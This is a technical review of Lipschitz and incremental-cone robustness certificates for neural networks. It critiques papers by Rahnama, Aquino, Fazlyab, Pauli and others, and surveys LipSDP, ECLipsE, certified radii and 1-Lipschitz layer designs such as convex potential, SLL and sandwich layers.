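### Lipschitz continuity, depth, skip connections and leaky ReLU

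The paper defines a map as robust on a set $U$ if there is a number $\gamma$ such that $\|\Delta y\| \le \gamma\|\Delta u\|$ for any two inputs in $U$. If the same $\gamma$ must work for all pairs, this is Lipschitz continuity on $U$, and the map must be continuous there. The paper nevertheless describes its definition as more general than Lipschitz continuity and suggests that it might even allow discontinuous maps. It would allow them if $\gamma$ could vary from pair to pair, but then nearly every map would qualify, including the gate that jumps.

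Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff also conclude that an attack's success does not depend on a network's depth, and that the first and last layers have the most influence. They base this on the matrix $P$, where the global $\delta$ and $\nu$ appear only in the corner entries. But ReLU and leaky ReLU satisfy $\varphi(ks) = k\varphi(s)$ for positive $k$, so dividing the first layer's weights and biases by 10 and multiplying the second layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. The norm of the first layer therefore has no special influence. The Lipschitz bound also grows with depth, since a limit of 1.83 per layer gives a bound of 6.1 for three layers and about 420 for ten.

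For a residual block $y = u + F(u)$, the preprint concludes that the skip connection makes the block less robust and that the branch $F$ needs tighter limits. Its algebra correctly relates the block's $(\delta, \nu)$ to the branch's, but the preprint then applies the relation in reverse. Adding the input to the branch's output raises both slopes by 1. In one design, the branch has $\delta = 0.351$ and $\nu = 0.711$, so its slopes are 1.36 and 1.48, and the block's should be 2.36 and 2.48. The preprint instead assigns the block $\delta = 1.16$ and $\nu = 0.20$, which give slopes of about 0.32 and 0.55.

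A skip connection can raise or lower the gain, depending on the branch. If the branch has slopes between −1.5 and −0.5, the skip reduces the gain bound from 1.5 to 0.5. The experiments do not show how skips affect the gain, because they compare methods of training residual networks, not networks with and without skips. The norm limits in those experiments also did not come from the theory. For these slope bounds, the formula permits a norm of 12.2, but the two ImageNet networks that use them have limits of 1.61 and 2.06.

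Rahnama and colleagues also suggest that leaky ReLU is more robust than ReLU because its lower slope is positive. A positive lower slope helps with inverting a layer but does not suppress perturbations. Both activations have an upper slope of 1, so they have the same gain bound. For a single layer with given weights, leaky ReLU's output changes at least as much as ReLU's, since it passes on a fraction of the changes that ReLU blocks. Leaky ReLU may still help in training, as some experiments the paper cites found, but the cone does not explain why.

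### The 2022 successor

Rahnama returned to the problem with four new co-authors. Aquino, Rahnama and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks in Neural Networks Using Incremental Dissipativity*, begin with the cone of the activation instead of the norm of the weights. Let the activation have slopes $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and write $m = (\alpha + \beta)/2$ and $p = \alpha\beta$. Give each neuron's inequality a nonnegative weight, and put these weights on the diagonal of a matrix $\Lambda$. The layer lies in the cone with parameters $\delta$ and $\nu$ if some $\Lambda$ leaves the matrix

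$$\begin{pmatrix} \Lambda - \delta I & \tfrac12 I - m\Lambda W \\ \tfrac12 I - mW^\top\Lambda & p\,W^\top\Lambda W - \nu I \end{pmatrix}$$

without negative eigenvalues.

This certificate is valid for layers of equal width, and it correctly rejects the earlier counterexample, a ReLU neuron with $W = -1$ and $\nu = 0.24$. In that case $p = 0$, so the lower right entry is −0.24 and no choice of $\Lambda$ can make the matrix pass.

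Checking the matrix inequality at every training step is slow, so Aquino and colleagues derive a limit on the spectral norm that implies it. For ReLU the limit simplifies to

$$\|W\| \le \frac{2\left(-\nu - \tfrac12\right)}{\delta - \nu}.$$

Their experiments use $\delta = 0.4$ and $\nu = -2$ for the whole network. If a single ReLU layer had this pair, the limit on the norm of $W$ would be 1.25. The cone for this pair has a lower slope of −1.31. A norm limit still allows $W$ to reverse its input, so no limit above 1.31 could be correct. The formula is therefore sound and close to the best possible. The preprint, *Robustness against Adversarial Attacks in Neural Networks using Incremental Dissipativity* (Aquino, Rahnama and colleagues, 2021), called the norm bound equivalent to the certificate. The published letter correctly calls it sufficient.

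For both ReLU and leaky ReLU, calculation shows that the norm condition can hold only if $\nu$ is below −½. A positive $\nu$ therefore makes the condition impossible to satisfy, although Aquino and colleagues remark only that it makes this harder. Every cone that the condition certifies has a negative lower slope.

The step from layers to the whole network is less secure. The letter's joining matrix contains $\delta_1 - \nu_2$ where the derivation gives $-\delta_1 - \nu_2$. With the printed sign, the test always fails when $\delta_1$ is positive and $\nu_2$ is negative. With the derived sign, it works for some networks, such as three ReLU layers whose weight matrices are the identity, with the global pair $\delta = 0.4$, $\nu = -2$. The joining theorem and the norm limit still use an inner product between a layer's input and its output, so they do not cover layers whose input and output have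 different dimensions.

The letter also gives the wrong sector for its experiments. It states slopes of −0.215 and 0.465 for $\delta = 0.4$ and $\nu = -2$, but by its own definition they are −1.31 and 3.81. The printed slopes belong to $\delta = 4$ and $\nu = -0.4$. The correct Lipschitz bound is therefore 3.81, about eight times as large as the 0.465 implied by the printed slopes.

Aquino and colleagues tested the norm limits on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using leaky ReLU networks and attacks of sizes from 0.1 to 0.5. Their networks were more accurate under attack than both ordinary networks and networks trained with a penalty on the squared weights, and the advantage was larger against stronger attacks. They concede that a bound on the output change cannot protect an image that lies very close to a boundary between classes.

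The letter's only comment on the 2020 paper is that "no certificate was presented". Rahnama is a co-author of the letter, so this is mild self-criticism. No one appears to have published a correction, a reply or a longer critique.

If every layer uses the same pair, the corrected method's joining test requires $\delta > -\nu$, which keeps the norm limit for ReLU below 1. This is stricter than the limit of 1.0 on every layer that lowered AlexNet's accuracy on unperturbed images by 30 points. Much of this loss comes from certifying each layer separately, without regard to how one layer's weights line up with the next. Aquino and colleagues accept it because the computation needed to solve a single matrix inequality for the whole network increases quickly as the network grows.

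## Bounding a whole network by semidefinite programming

A product of layer norms is exact only if the worst directions of successive layers line up. Otherwise the product overstates the combined effect, as with the two diagonal matrices above, and the excess compounds with depth. If misalignment reduces the possible stretch by a fifth at each of the nine connections between layers in a ten-layer network, the product is too high by a factor of $1/0.8^9 \approx 7.5$.

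The norm of the product of the weight matrices doesn't give a network's Lipschitz constant, because the activations between the matrices rescale each entry by a different factor. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) therefore computes an upper bound. Its method, LipSDP, keeps all the weight matrices together in one test and replaces only the activations with inequalities.

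### One inequality for each neuron

Take a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = W_2\,\varphi(W_1x + b_1) + b_2$, whose activation has slopes between 0 and 1. For two inputs that differ by $\Delta x$, let $\Delta v = W_1\Delta x$ be the change entering the neurons and $\Delta z$ the change leaving them. Neuron $i$ multiplies its change by some factor between 0 and 1, so

$$\Delta z_i\,(\Delta v_i - \Delta z_i) \ge 0.$$

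This is the incremental sector inequality for slopes 0 and 1. Multiply it by $2\lambda_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is any nonnegative number, and add over the neurons. The sum is still nonnegative. The output changes by $\Delta y = W_2\Delta z$, so the bound $\|\Delta y\|^2 \le L^2\|\Delta x\|^2$ follows if

$$L^2\|\Delta x\|^2 - \|W_2\Delta z\|^2 \;\ge\; 2\sum_i \lambda_i\,\Delta z_i(\Delta v_i - \Delta z_i)$$

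for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$, including pairs that the network can never produce. Both sides are quadratic, so this is a condition on a matrix. With the weights $\lambda_i$ on the diagonal of $\Lambda$, it says that

$$\begin{pmatrix} L^2I & -W_1^\top\Lambda \\ -\Lambda W_1 & 2\Lambda - W_2^\top W_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

has no negative eigenvalues. The unknowns $L^2$ and $\lambda_i$ enter linearly, so finding the smallest $L^2$ is a semidefinite program, and standard solvers can find its global minimum.

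For the earlier example with $W_1 = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.1)$ and $W_2 = \mathrm{diag}(0.1, 1)$, the condition splits into one part per neuron. A neuron with incoming weight $p$ and outgoing weight $q$ requires

$$L^2 \ge \frac{p^2\lambda^2}{2\lambda - q^2},$$

and the right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = q^2$, where it equals $p^2q^2$. The best weights are therefore 0.01 and 1, and both neurons give $L = 0.1$, the true Lipschitz constant.

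Fazlyab and colleagues also propose a variant that needs less computation because it uses a single weight for each layer. Here it gives 0.505, at $\lambda = 0.505$. This is the best bound that can be derived from the cone of the whole hidden vector alone, because a test with one quadratic constraint is exact, by the S-lemma. The drop from 0.505 to 0.1 comes entirely from weighting the neurons separately.

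The biases do not appear in the matrix, so the bound has to hold for every choice of biases. It can therefore be much larger than the Lipschitz constant of a particular network. For example, the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, which has Lipschitz constant 1, but LipSDP gives 2. Adding a bias of 1 to both neurons would make them both active near zero, where the slope would then be 2.

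The norm of the product of all the weight matrices is not always a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, although Fazlyab and colleagues treat it as one. For the same network, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the norm is 2, twice the true constant. On networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST, the LipSDP bounds came close to this norm, which shows that no method that ignores the biases and uses only the slope range could have done much better. It does not establish the paper's conclusion that the bounds nearly coincide with the true constants. On the same networks, LipSDP gave smaller bounds than the averaged-operator method of Combettes and Pesquet, whose computation time grows exponentially with the number of layers.

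### The error in the coupled version

The most ambitious variant in the 2019 paper went further and added inequalities that link pairs of neurons. Since every neuron applies the same function $\varphi$, the paper claimed that

$$(\Delta z_i - \Delta z_j)\big[(\Delta v_i - \Delta v_j) - (\Delta z_i - \Delta z_j)\big] \ge 0$$

for any two neurons $i$ and $j$. Weighting these inequalities puts entries off the diagonal of $\Lambda$ and makes the bound smaller.

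The claim is false. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample with two ReLU neurons. Suppose their inputs are $(0, 1)$ in one case and $(-1.5, 0)$ in the other. Then the inputs differ by $\Delta v = (1.5, 1)$ and the outputs by $\Delta z = (0, 1)$. Subtracting the second neuron's change from the first's gives 0.5 for the inputs and −1 for the outputs, so the left side is $-1 \times (0.5 + 1) = -1.5$. The paper prints −2 where its normalisation gives −3, but this error does not affect the conclusion.

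Pauli and colleagues also gave a complete network for which the coupled test fails:

$$f(x) = \tanh(x+1) - \tanh(x-1) - 0.5.$$

The counterexample is a network with two neurons whose output resembles a cosine between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$. Both neurons have incoming weight −1, and their outgoing weights are −1 and 1. Both therefore receive the same change, $\Delta v_1 = \Delta v_2$, and the coupled inequality reduces to $-(\Delta z_1 - \Delta z_2)^2 \ge 0$. This requires $\Delta z_1 = \Delta z_2$, which would keep the output constant, but the output rises by 0.84 when $x$ rises from −1.5 to −0.5. The matrix test thus accepts every positive $L$, although the function's steepest slope is about 0.93. With diagonal weights, the calculation gives $L = 1$, while the product of norms is 2.

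The original proof fails when it moves from the neurons' values to changes in those values. For a single input, $\varphi(v_i) - \varphi(v_j)$ obeys the slope restriction because both values lie on the same graph. But the change in neuron $i$'s output is a function of $\Delta v_i$ that depends on the starting value $v_i$, so the function can differ between neurons. The proof shifts the activation separately at each neuron, then applies a lemma that requires the same function at all of them. Zames–Falb multipliers fail similarly for changes in a signal, because the function can differ from one moment to the next.

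The variants with one weight per neuron or per layer do not use the false inequality, so they and the MNIST comparisons remain valid. Only the experiment with coupled pairs in a layer of 100 neurons is no longer meaningful. Later papers generally use diagonal weights. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) describes the resulting constraints as standard, and *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) states them for diagonal weights only. But the 2026 survey by Luo and colleagues still cites the original lemma for the set of permitted weights, so anyone who implements the method from the survey should check that $\Lambda$ is diagonal.

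Pauli and colleagues used the corrected test to train networks. The test contains the product $\Lambda W_1$, so they fix $\Lambda$ in advance to make the condition convex in the weight matrices. Training then alternates between reducing the error on the data and solving a semidefinite program for a second copy of the weights. This copy is close to the first and satisfies the required bound at every iteration, so the guarantee applies to it. The method requires solving one semidefinite program per iteration, and the bound is looser whenever the fixed $\Lambda$ is a poor choice.

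### Certifying other cones

Nothing in the derivation depends on the left-hand side being a Lipschitz bound. Hashemi and colleagues replace $L^2\|\Delta x\|^2 - \|\Delta y\|^2$ with an arbitrary quadratic expression in $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$, and their theorem covers any number of layers. If the expression is at least as large as the weighted sum of the neurons' inequalities, it is nonnegative for every pair of inputs. Some useful choices are these:

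| Property to certify | Expression that must be nonnegative |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant at most $L$ | $L^2\lVert\Delta x\rVert^2 - \lVert\Delta y\rVert^2$ |
| Incremental cone with centre $K$ and radius $r$ | $r^2\lVert\Delta x\rVert^2 - \lVert\Delta y - K\Delta x\rVert^2$ |
| One-sided bound $\mu$ | $\mu\lVert\Delta x\rVert^2 - \langle\Delta x, \Delta y\rangle$ |
| Invertibility with margin $m > 0$ | $\langle\Delta x, \Delta y\rangle - m\lVert\Delta x\rVert^2$ |

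The solver can search for the cone's centre $K$ as well as its radius $r$, because $K$ appears only inside a squared norm, which keeps the problem convex. In the diagonal example it finds $K = 0.05I$ and $r = 0.05$. The formula that treats the hidden layer as a single cone gave the same centre but a radius of 0.5.

A one-sided bound limits how far the output can move in the same direction as the input, but not in the opposite direction. For example, the map $y = -100x$ has Lipschitz constant 100 but one-sided bound −100. One-sided bounds are useful when a network describes motion, as in $\dot x = f(x)$. The squared distance between two trajectories changes at the rate $2\langle\Delta x, \Delta y\rangle$, so if the bound $\mu$ is negative, the trajectories approach each other, however large the Lipschitz constant is.

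For a plain ReLU network, no choice of weights $\lambda_i$ can certify the invertibility condition over all inputs, because setting $\Delta z = 0$ satisfies every neuron's inequality for any $\Delta x$ and leaves the output unchanged. Certification requires an activation with a positive lower slope, such as leaky ReLU, or a skip connection that carries the input past the neurons.

Restricting the inputs to a region can also help, because the test can then use a narrower range of slopes for each neuron. Hashemi and colleagues find the interval that each neuron's input can reach by propagating upper and lower limits through the layers.

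In the tanh network above, the slope of each neuron stays between about 0.36 and 0.49 for inputs between −0.1 and 0.1. The two neurons' contributions have opposite signs, so the local bound is the difference between these limits, about 0.13. This equals the network's actual maximum slope in the region, whereas the global bound is 1. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) proves that narrower slope intervals can never worsen the bound if one then chooses the best weights.

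### Larger networks

For a deep network, the test has one diagonal matrix $\Lambda_k$ per hidden layer, and the size of the test grows with the total number of neurons. Fazlyab and colleagues timed their method on a computer with nine cores and 16 GB of memory. With one weight per neuron, a single hidden layer of 500 neurons took 5 seconds, 1,500 took 82 seconds and 3,000 took 735 seconds, about nine times as long as 1,500. With one weight per layer, 3,000 neurons still took 473 seconds.

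Bounding their largest network, which had 50,000 neurons in 500 layers, took about 12 minutes, but only because they cut it into five-layer pieces and multiplied the pieces' bounds. This brings back the misalignment problem at each of the 99 cuts.

The matrix has a helpful structure, since each layer interacts only with its neighbours. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, used this to split the large constraint into an equivalent set of smaller ones, with no loss of accuracy. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, went on to process the network one layer at a time. With the weights suitably rescaled, their recursion is

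$$M_0 = I, \qquad M_k = \Lambda_k - \tfrac14\Lambda_kW_kM_{k-1}^{-1}W_k^\top\Lambda_k,$$

and for a network with $\ell$ layers the bound is $L^2 = \|W_\ell M_{\ell-1}^{-1}W_\ell^\top\|$.

The matrices $M_k$ have a simple geometric meaning. Completing the square shows that the change $\Delta z_k$ after layer $k$ always satisfies

$$\Delta z_k^\top M_k\,\Delta z_k \le \|\Delta x\|^2.$$

Every change that a unit-length input change can cause therefore lies in an ellipsoid. The product of norms uses only the radius of a ball containing these changes, so it does not account for the directions in which they are small. In the diagonal example, the best weights give $M_1 = \mathrm{diag}(1, 100)$, an ellipse with half-axes 1 and 0.1. The second layer multiplies the long axis by 0.1 and the short one by 1, so the bound is 0.1.

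For given weights the recursion is equivalent to the full test. The approximation lies in how Xu and Sivaranjani choose the weights. ECLipsE solves a small semidefinite program for each layer that takes only the next layer's matrix into account. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses a single weight per layer, given by the formula

$$\lambda_k = \frac{2}{\|W_kM_{k-1}^{-1}W_k^\top\|},$$

so it needs no semidefinite program at all. With this choice, $M_k^{-1}$ is never larger than $\|W_kM_{k-1}^{-1}W_k^\top\|\,I$, which means that the final bound never exceeds the product of norms.

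The methods give the following bounds for the two small networks of this section, by calculation:

| Method | Diagonal ReLU network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 1 | 2 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Conic formula of Combettes and Pesquet | 0.55 | 1 |
| LipSDP, one weight per layer | 0.505 | 1 |
| LipSDP, one weight per neuron | 0.1 | 1 |
| ECLipsE | 0.1 | 1 |
| True constant | 0.1 | 0.93 |

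ECLipsE matches LipSDP here because a network with one hidden layer leaves it nothing to approximate. In deeper networks the two can differ. Xu and Sivaranjani report speed-ups of up to several thousand times, depending on the algorithm and the depth, with bounds very close to those of earlier methods and sometimes better. (A full LipSDP solution with one weight per neuron cannot lose to ECLipsE, so the better results must be against methods that had made other compromises, such as cutting the network into pieces.)

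*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) compares the current options. ECLipsE's memory use does not grow with depth, and its running time grows in proportion to depth. In practice, even the running time of ECLipsE-Fast barely depends on depth, but its bounds are usually looser. Several newer variants keep the closed formulas and choose the weights better, for example by giving each neuron its own scale. EP-LipSDP instead rewrites the original LipSDP program as an eigenvalue problem with the same optimum, so that gradient-type methods can solve it with much less memory.

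Any of these methods can handle a convolution written out as a full matrix, but the matrix gets very large. A layer that maps 64 channels of 32 by 32 pixels to 64 channels of the same size has a matrix with $65{,}536^2$ entries, which take up about 34 GB in double precision. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer developed versions that use the structure of the convolution instead, first for one-dimensional signals and then for general architectures. *LipKernel* (2024) cites both and uses the related idea of dissipative layers to design convolutional networks.

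Some activations do not act on one entry at a time. MaxMin, for example, sorts its inputs in pairs, so changing one input can change the other neuron's output. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) supplies inequalities for MaxMin and two related activations. These inequalities can validly couple neurons. One reason is that sorting a pair preserves its sum, so the changes in the two outputs add up to the same total as the changes in the two inputs.

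Despite this progress, methods based on LipSDP still generally scale much worse than the product of norms, according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025). For very large networks, one must therefore often use the product or a bound that is only moderately tighter.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

Suppose class $i$ has the highest score at the input $x$, and let its margin be its lead over the runner-up,

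$$m(x) = f_i(x) - \max_{j \ne i} f_j(x).$$

A perturbation $\delta$ changes the lead over class $j$ by $\Delta y_i - \Delta y_j$. This is the inner product of $\Delta y$ with a vector that has one entry 1, one entry −1 and zeros elsewhere, whose length is $\sqrt2$. If the vector of scores has Lipschitz constant $L$, the lead can therefore shrink by at most $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$, and the decision cannot change as long as

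$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Fazlyab and colleagues prove the same formula by measuring the distance from the score vector to the nearest boundary between classes.

Hashemi and colleagues give an MNIST example using a ReLU network with hidden layers of 100, 50 and 50 neurons. For one image the margin was about 15.76 and the global bound was $L = 14.38$, so the certified radius is $15.76/(1.414 \times 14.38) \approx 0.775$. No perturbation of smaller Euclidean length can change the decision, and the check takes a single division once $L$ is known.

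The factor $\sqrt2$ covers the case in which the two leading scores move by equal amounts in opposite directions. Bounding each score difference directly often gives a tighter result. Replacing the last weight matrix with the difference between its rows $i$ and $j$ gives a network whose single output is the difference between scores $i$ and $j$, and LipSDP then gives a Lipschitz constant $L_{ij}$ for that difference. This constant is never more than $\sqrt2\,L$ and can be much smaller if the two scores tend to rise and fall together. With ten classes, covering every pair takes 45 semidefinite programs instead of one.

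The radius is inversely proportional to $L$, so training methods that lower $L$ without shrinking the margins enlarge the radius. In the experiments of Fazlyab and colleagues, two kinds of robust training gave much lower bounds than ordinary training. Leaky ReLU networks had higher bounds than ReLU networks of the same shape and accuracy, which counts against Rahnama and colleagues' suggestion that leaky ReLU is more robust.

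### Flat regions and other norms

A global constant has to hold at the steepest point in the input space, even if no image lies near it. For the MNIST image above, the local bound was 6.75, less than half the global one. A local bound can only be used if it covers the whole region to be certified. A larger region usually has a larger bound, so Hashemi and colleagues used bisection to find the size at which the region matched the certified radius. This gave a guarantee against any change of up to 0.0589 in every pixel, compared with 0.0277 from the global constant. But each image needs its own search, which involves solving several semidefinite programs, whereas the global constant applies to all images.

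On random tanh networks, the local bound rose towards the global one as the region grew, so it improves on the global bound most for small perturbations. Mixed-integer programming can compute exact local constants for small ReLU networks, but it soon becomes intractable as the networks grow. Sampling gradients takes little compute, but it can miss the steepest point and so gives no guarantee.

The per-pixel figures involve a second loss. If each of $n$ pixels changes by $\varepsilon$, the perturbation has Euclidean length $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$. With 784 pixels the factor is 28, so the Euclidean radius of 0.775 becomes 0.0277 per pixel. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels the factor is about 388. This conversion is exact only if the worst perturbation spreads evenly over the image. If a score depended on a single pixel, the true per-pixel radius would equal the Euclidean one, and the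 conversion would understate it by a factor of 28 on MNIST.

One can also build the test around another norm from the start. Drummond, Guiver and Turner (2024), in *Convex neural network synthesis for robustness in the 1-norm*, bound the sum of the absolute changes in the outputs. They write $|s|$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(s) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-s)$, so the norm becomes a layer of neurons with slopes between 0 and 1. Their program starts from a trained network and searches for similar weights with a better bound. However, the bound includes a constant term, and unless that term is zero, the bound does not go to zero as the perturbation does.

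Calculation suggests that this search can also be convex with the Euclidean norm, although Drummond and colleagues attribute its convexity to the 1-norm and say the Euclidean norm would multiply unknowns together. Treating each product $\Lambda_kW_k$ as a single unknown makes the LipSDP condition linear except for the squared norm of the output, which a standard rearrangement also makes linear. Their requirement that each new weight stay close to the old one is linear in the same unknowns.

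## Networks built to satisfy a conic bound

A designer can compute a network's weights from free parameters using a formula that keeps the network within the Lipschitz bound for every parameter value, so the bound doesn't have to be checked after training. In the simplest version, each layer uses $W/\|W\|$ in place of $W$, which gives its weight matrix norm 1 for any nonzero $W$. Training adjusts the free parameters by ordinary gradient descent. By contrast, the method of Pauli and colleagues solves a semidefinite program at every iteration, and Revay and colleagues report that it took almost 50 times as long as unconstrained training.

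A network of such layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The constant may be far below 1 if the directions in which the layers have the largest gain do not align, and the certified radius is then too small by the same factor. The formula should therefore allow the network's Lipschitz constant to come close to 1.

Orthogonal weight matrices help because they preserve the length of every change. One can build them from any square matrix $\theta$ by setting $S = \theta - \theta^\top$ and taking the Cayley transform

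$$W = (I - S)^{-1}(I + S).$$

Since $\langle x, Sx\rangle = 0$ for every $x$, the vectors $(I+S)x$ and $(I-S)x$ have the same length, and so do $x$ and $Wx$.

The activations still shorten changes in their input. A stack of norm-limited layers can have a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere only if every layer passes the change on in full. A ReLU does this only while it is active, and a network whose neurons are always active is linear. Brau and colleagues recount that such ReLU stacks therefore cannot represent even the absolute value without losing gradient. One remedy is to use activations that preserve length, such as MaxMin, which sorts pairs of entries. Another is to add a skip connection.

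### Convex potential layers

Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, start from a ball rolling downhill without inertia. If a point moves along $\dot x = -\nabla f(x)$ and $f$ is convex, two such points never move apart. A residual block resembles one time step of this motion:

$$y = x - h\,\nabla f(x).$$

If the step $h$ is too long, the points can overshoot and end up farther apart than they began. The gradient's cone determines how long the step can be. Suppose $f$ is convex and $L$-smooth, meaning its gradient has Lipschitz constant $L$. Where second derivatives exist, their matrix is symmetric, with eigenvalues between 0 and $L$. It differs from $\tfrac L2 I$ by at most $\tfrac L2$ in spectral norm, so $\nabla f$ has an incremental cone with centre and radius $L/2$, or slopes 0 and $L$. Multiplying by $-h$ and adding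 the input gives the block slopes of $1 - hL$ and 1. At $h = 2/L$ these are −1 and 1, so the block has centre 0 and radius 1. A longer step would allow a gain above 1.

To obtain a layer, Meunier and colleagues choose an $f$ whose gradient is $W^\top\sigma(Wx + b)$, where $\sigma$ has slopes between 0 and 1. Its smoothness constant is at most $\|W\|^2$, which leads to the convex potential layer

$$y = x - \frac{2}{\|W\|^2}\,W^\top\sigma(Wx + b).$$

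The branch alone can have a gain of 2, but its output opposes the input, so the block's gain never exceeds 1. The general bound for residual blocks, $1 + \rho$, would give 3 here because it doesn't account for the sign of the branch.

With one input, one ReLU and no bias, the layer is $x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = -|x|$. Up to sign, this is the absolute value function, which norm-limited ReLU stacks cannot represent. In more dimensions, a single neuron reflects every point on one side of a plane across it and leaves the rest unchanged.

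### Choosing a scale for each neuron

Dividing by $\|W\|^2$ scales every neuron's contribution according to the strongest neuron. For $W = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.1)$ with ReLU and no bias, the first output entry is $-|x_1|$, but the second is $x_2 - 0.02\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, which is almost linear.

Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, replace the single scale with a diagonal matrix $T$. In their notation the transposes change places, and the layer is

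$$y = x - 2WT^{-1}\sigma(W^\top x + b).$$

They show that its gain is at most 1 if $T - W^\top W$ has no negative eigenvalues. The proof takes two lines. Let $\Delta z$ be the change leaving the neurons. Expanding the square gives

$$\|\Delta y\|^2 = \|\Delta x\|^2 - 4\langle W^\top\Delta x,\, T^{-1}\Delta z\rangle + 4\|WT^{-1}\Delta z\|^2.$$

The neurons' sector inequalities, weighted by $T^{-1}$, imply that the inner product is at least $\Delta z^\top T^{-1}\Delta z$. The condition on $T$ implies that the last squared norm is at most the same quantity, so the two terms add up to zero or less.

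This is LipSDP with the solution written down in advance, so training never has to call a solver. The choice $T = \|W\|^2I$ gives the convex potential layer. Araujo and colleagues' own layer, called SLL, uses

$$T_{ii} = \sum_j |W^\top W|_{ij}\,\frac{q_j}{q_i},$$

with a trainable positive number $q_i$ for each neuron. When every $q_i$ is 1, each diagonal entry of $T - W^\top W$ is at least as large as the other entries in its row combined, which rules out negative eigenvalues. Other values of $q_i$ only rescale the same argument. In the diagonal example, $T = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.01)$, and both outputs become negative absolute values.

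The same condition makes the linear layer $WT^{-1/2}x + b$ 1-Lipschitz. When every $q_i$ is 1, this is the almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) of Prach and Lampert.

### Sandwich layers

Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester (2023) put the activation between two matrices that share a fixed budget:

$$y = \sqrt2\,A^\top\Psi\,\sigma\!\left(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}Bx + b\right), \qquad AA^\top + BB^\top = I.$$

Here $\Psi$ is a positive diagonal matrix. Write $s = B^\top\Psi\Delta z$. The budget gives $\|\Delta y\|^2 = 2\|\Psi\Delta z\|^2 - 2\|s\|^2$, and the neurons' inequalities give $\|\Psi\Delta z\|^2 \le \sqrt2\,\langle\Delta x, s\rangle$. Hence

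$$\|\Delta y\|^2 \le 2\sqrt2\,\langle\Delta x, s\rangle - 2\|s\|^2 = \|\Delta x\|^2 - \|\Delta x - \sqrt2\,s\|^2,$$

which is at most $\|\Delta x\|^2$. An extended Cayley transform turns free parameters into suitable matrices $A$ and $B$.

The constraint allows layers that a limit on the product of norms would rule out. With $A = \mathrm{diag}(0.8, 0.6)$, $B = \mathrm{diag}(0.6, 0.8)$ and $\Psi = I$, the product of norms is 1.28, but each neuron has a gain of 0.96.

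Brau and colleagues print this layer as $A^\top\sigma(Bx + b)$, without $\Psi$ or the factors of $\sqrt2$. This version still satisfies the bound but is more restrictive than necessary. The same calculation shows that its gain never exceeds ½, so ten such layers in a row would shrink every change in the input at least a thousandfold. Anyone who implements the layer from the survey should restore the missing factors.

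*LDLT $\mathcal{L}$-Lipschitz Network* (2025) compares several of these designs by average rank, where 1 is best. Sandwich layers averaged 2.0 for accuracy, while orthogonal layers and SLL both averaged 3.4. The paper's test statistics correspond to six methods on 121 data sets.

### A lower slope as well as an upper one

A 1-Lipschitz network may ignore its input altogether. Some uses require the output to reflect every change in the input, for instance if one wants to run the network backwards. A cone with a positive lower slope $a$ provides this, and the convex potential construction extends to it directly:

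$$G(x) = ax + \frac{b-a}{\|W\|^2}\,W^\top\sigma(Wx + \beta).$$

Here $\beta$ is the bias, and the second term has slopes 0 and $b - a$, so $G$ has slopes $a$ and $b$. The iteration behind the inverse rule for cones can be used to invert $G$, and each step multiplies the error by at most $r/c = (b-a)/(b+a)$. With slopes 0.5 and 2 this factor is 0.6, so ten steps reduce the error to at most 0.6 per cent of its starting value.

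Wang, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and Manchester (2024) built a richer family, the monotone bi-Lipschitz networks. Their residual layers guarantee two properties:

$$\langle\Delta x, \Delta y\rangle \ge \mu\|\Delta x\|^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \|\Delta y\| \le \nu\|\Delta x\|.$$

Every map in the incremental cone with slopes $\mu$ and $\nu$ has both properties, but the converse is false. For example, the identity plus $\sqrt3$ times a 90-degree rotation has both properties with $\mu = 1$ and $\nu = 2$. Its output differs from 1.5 times the input by about 1.8 times the input's length, while the cone allows at most 0.5 times that length.

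Wang and colleagues certify their layers with incremental quadratic constraints, which give much tighter bounds than limits on the spectral norm. For example, the single-neuron map $y = x + 0.9\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ has slopes 1 and 1.9, so the ratio of its largest to smallest stretch is 1.9. A norm limit uses only the ReLU branch's gain of 0.9, which allows slopes from 0.1 to 1.9 and so bounds the ratio at 19.

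Orthogonal layers are then placed between the monotone ones. The whole network may no longer be monotone, because the orthogonal layers can turn a change in any direction, but the bounds on the change's length still hold. Four monotone layers with slopes bounded by 0.84 and 1.19 together multiply the length of every change by a factor between about 0.5 and 2.

Such networks can be used to learn a function with a single minimum. If $G$ is the network and $f(x) = \tfrac12\|G(x)\|^2$, then $\|\nabla f(x)\| \ge \mu\|G(x)\|$, where $\mu$ is now the lower bound for the whole network. The gradient is therefore zero only where $G(x) = 0$, which happens at exactly one point, even if $f$ is not convex.

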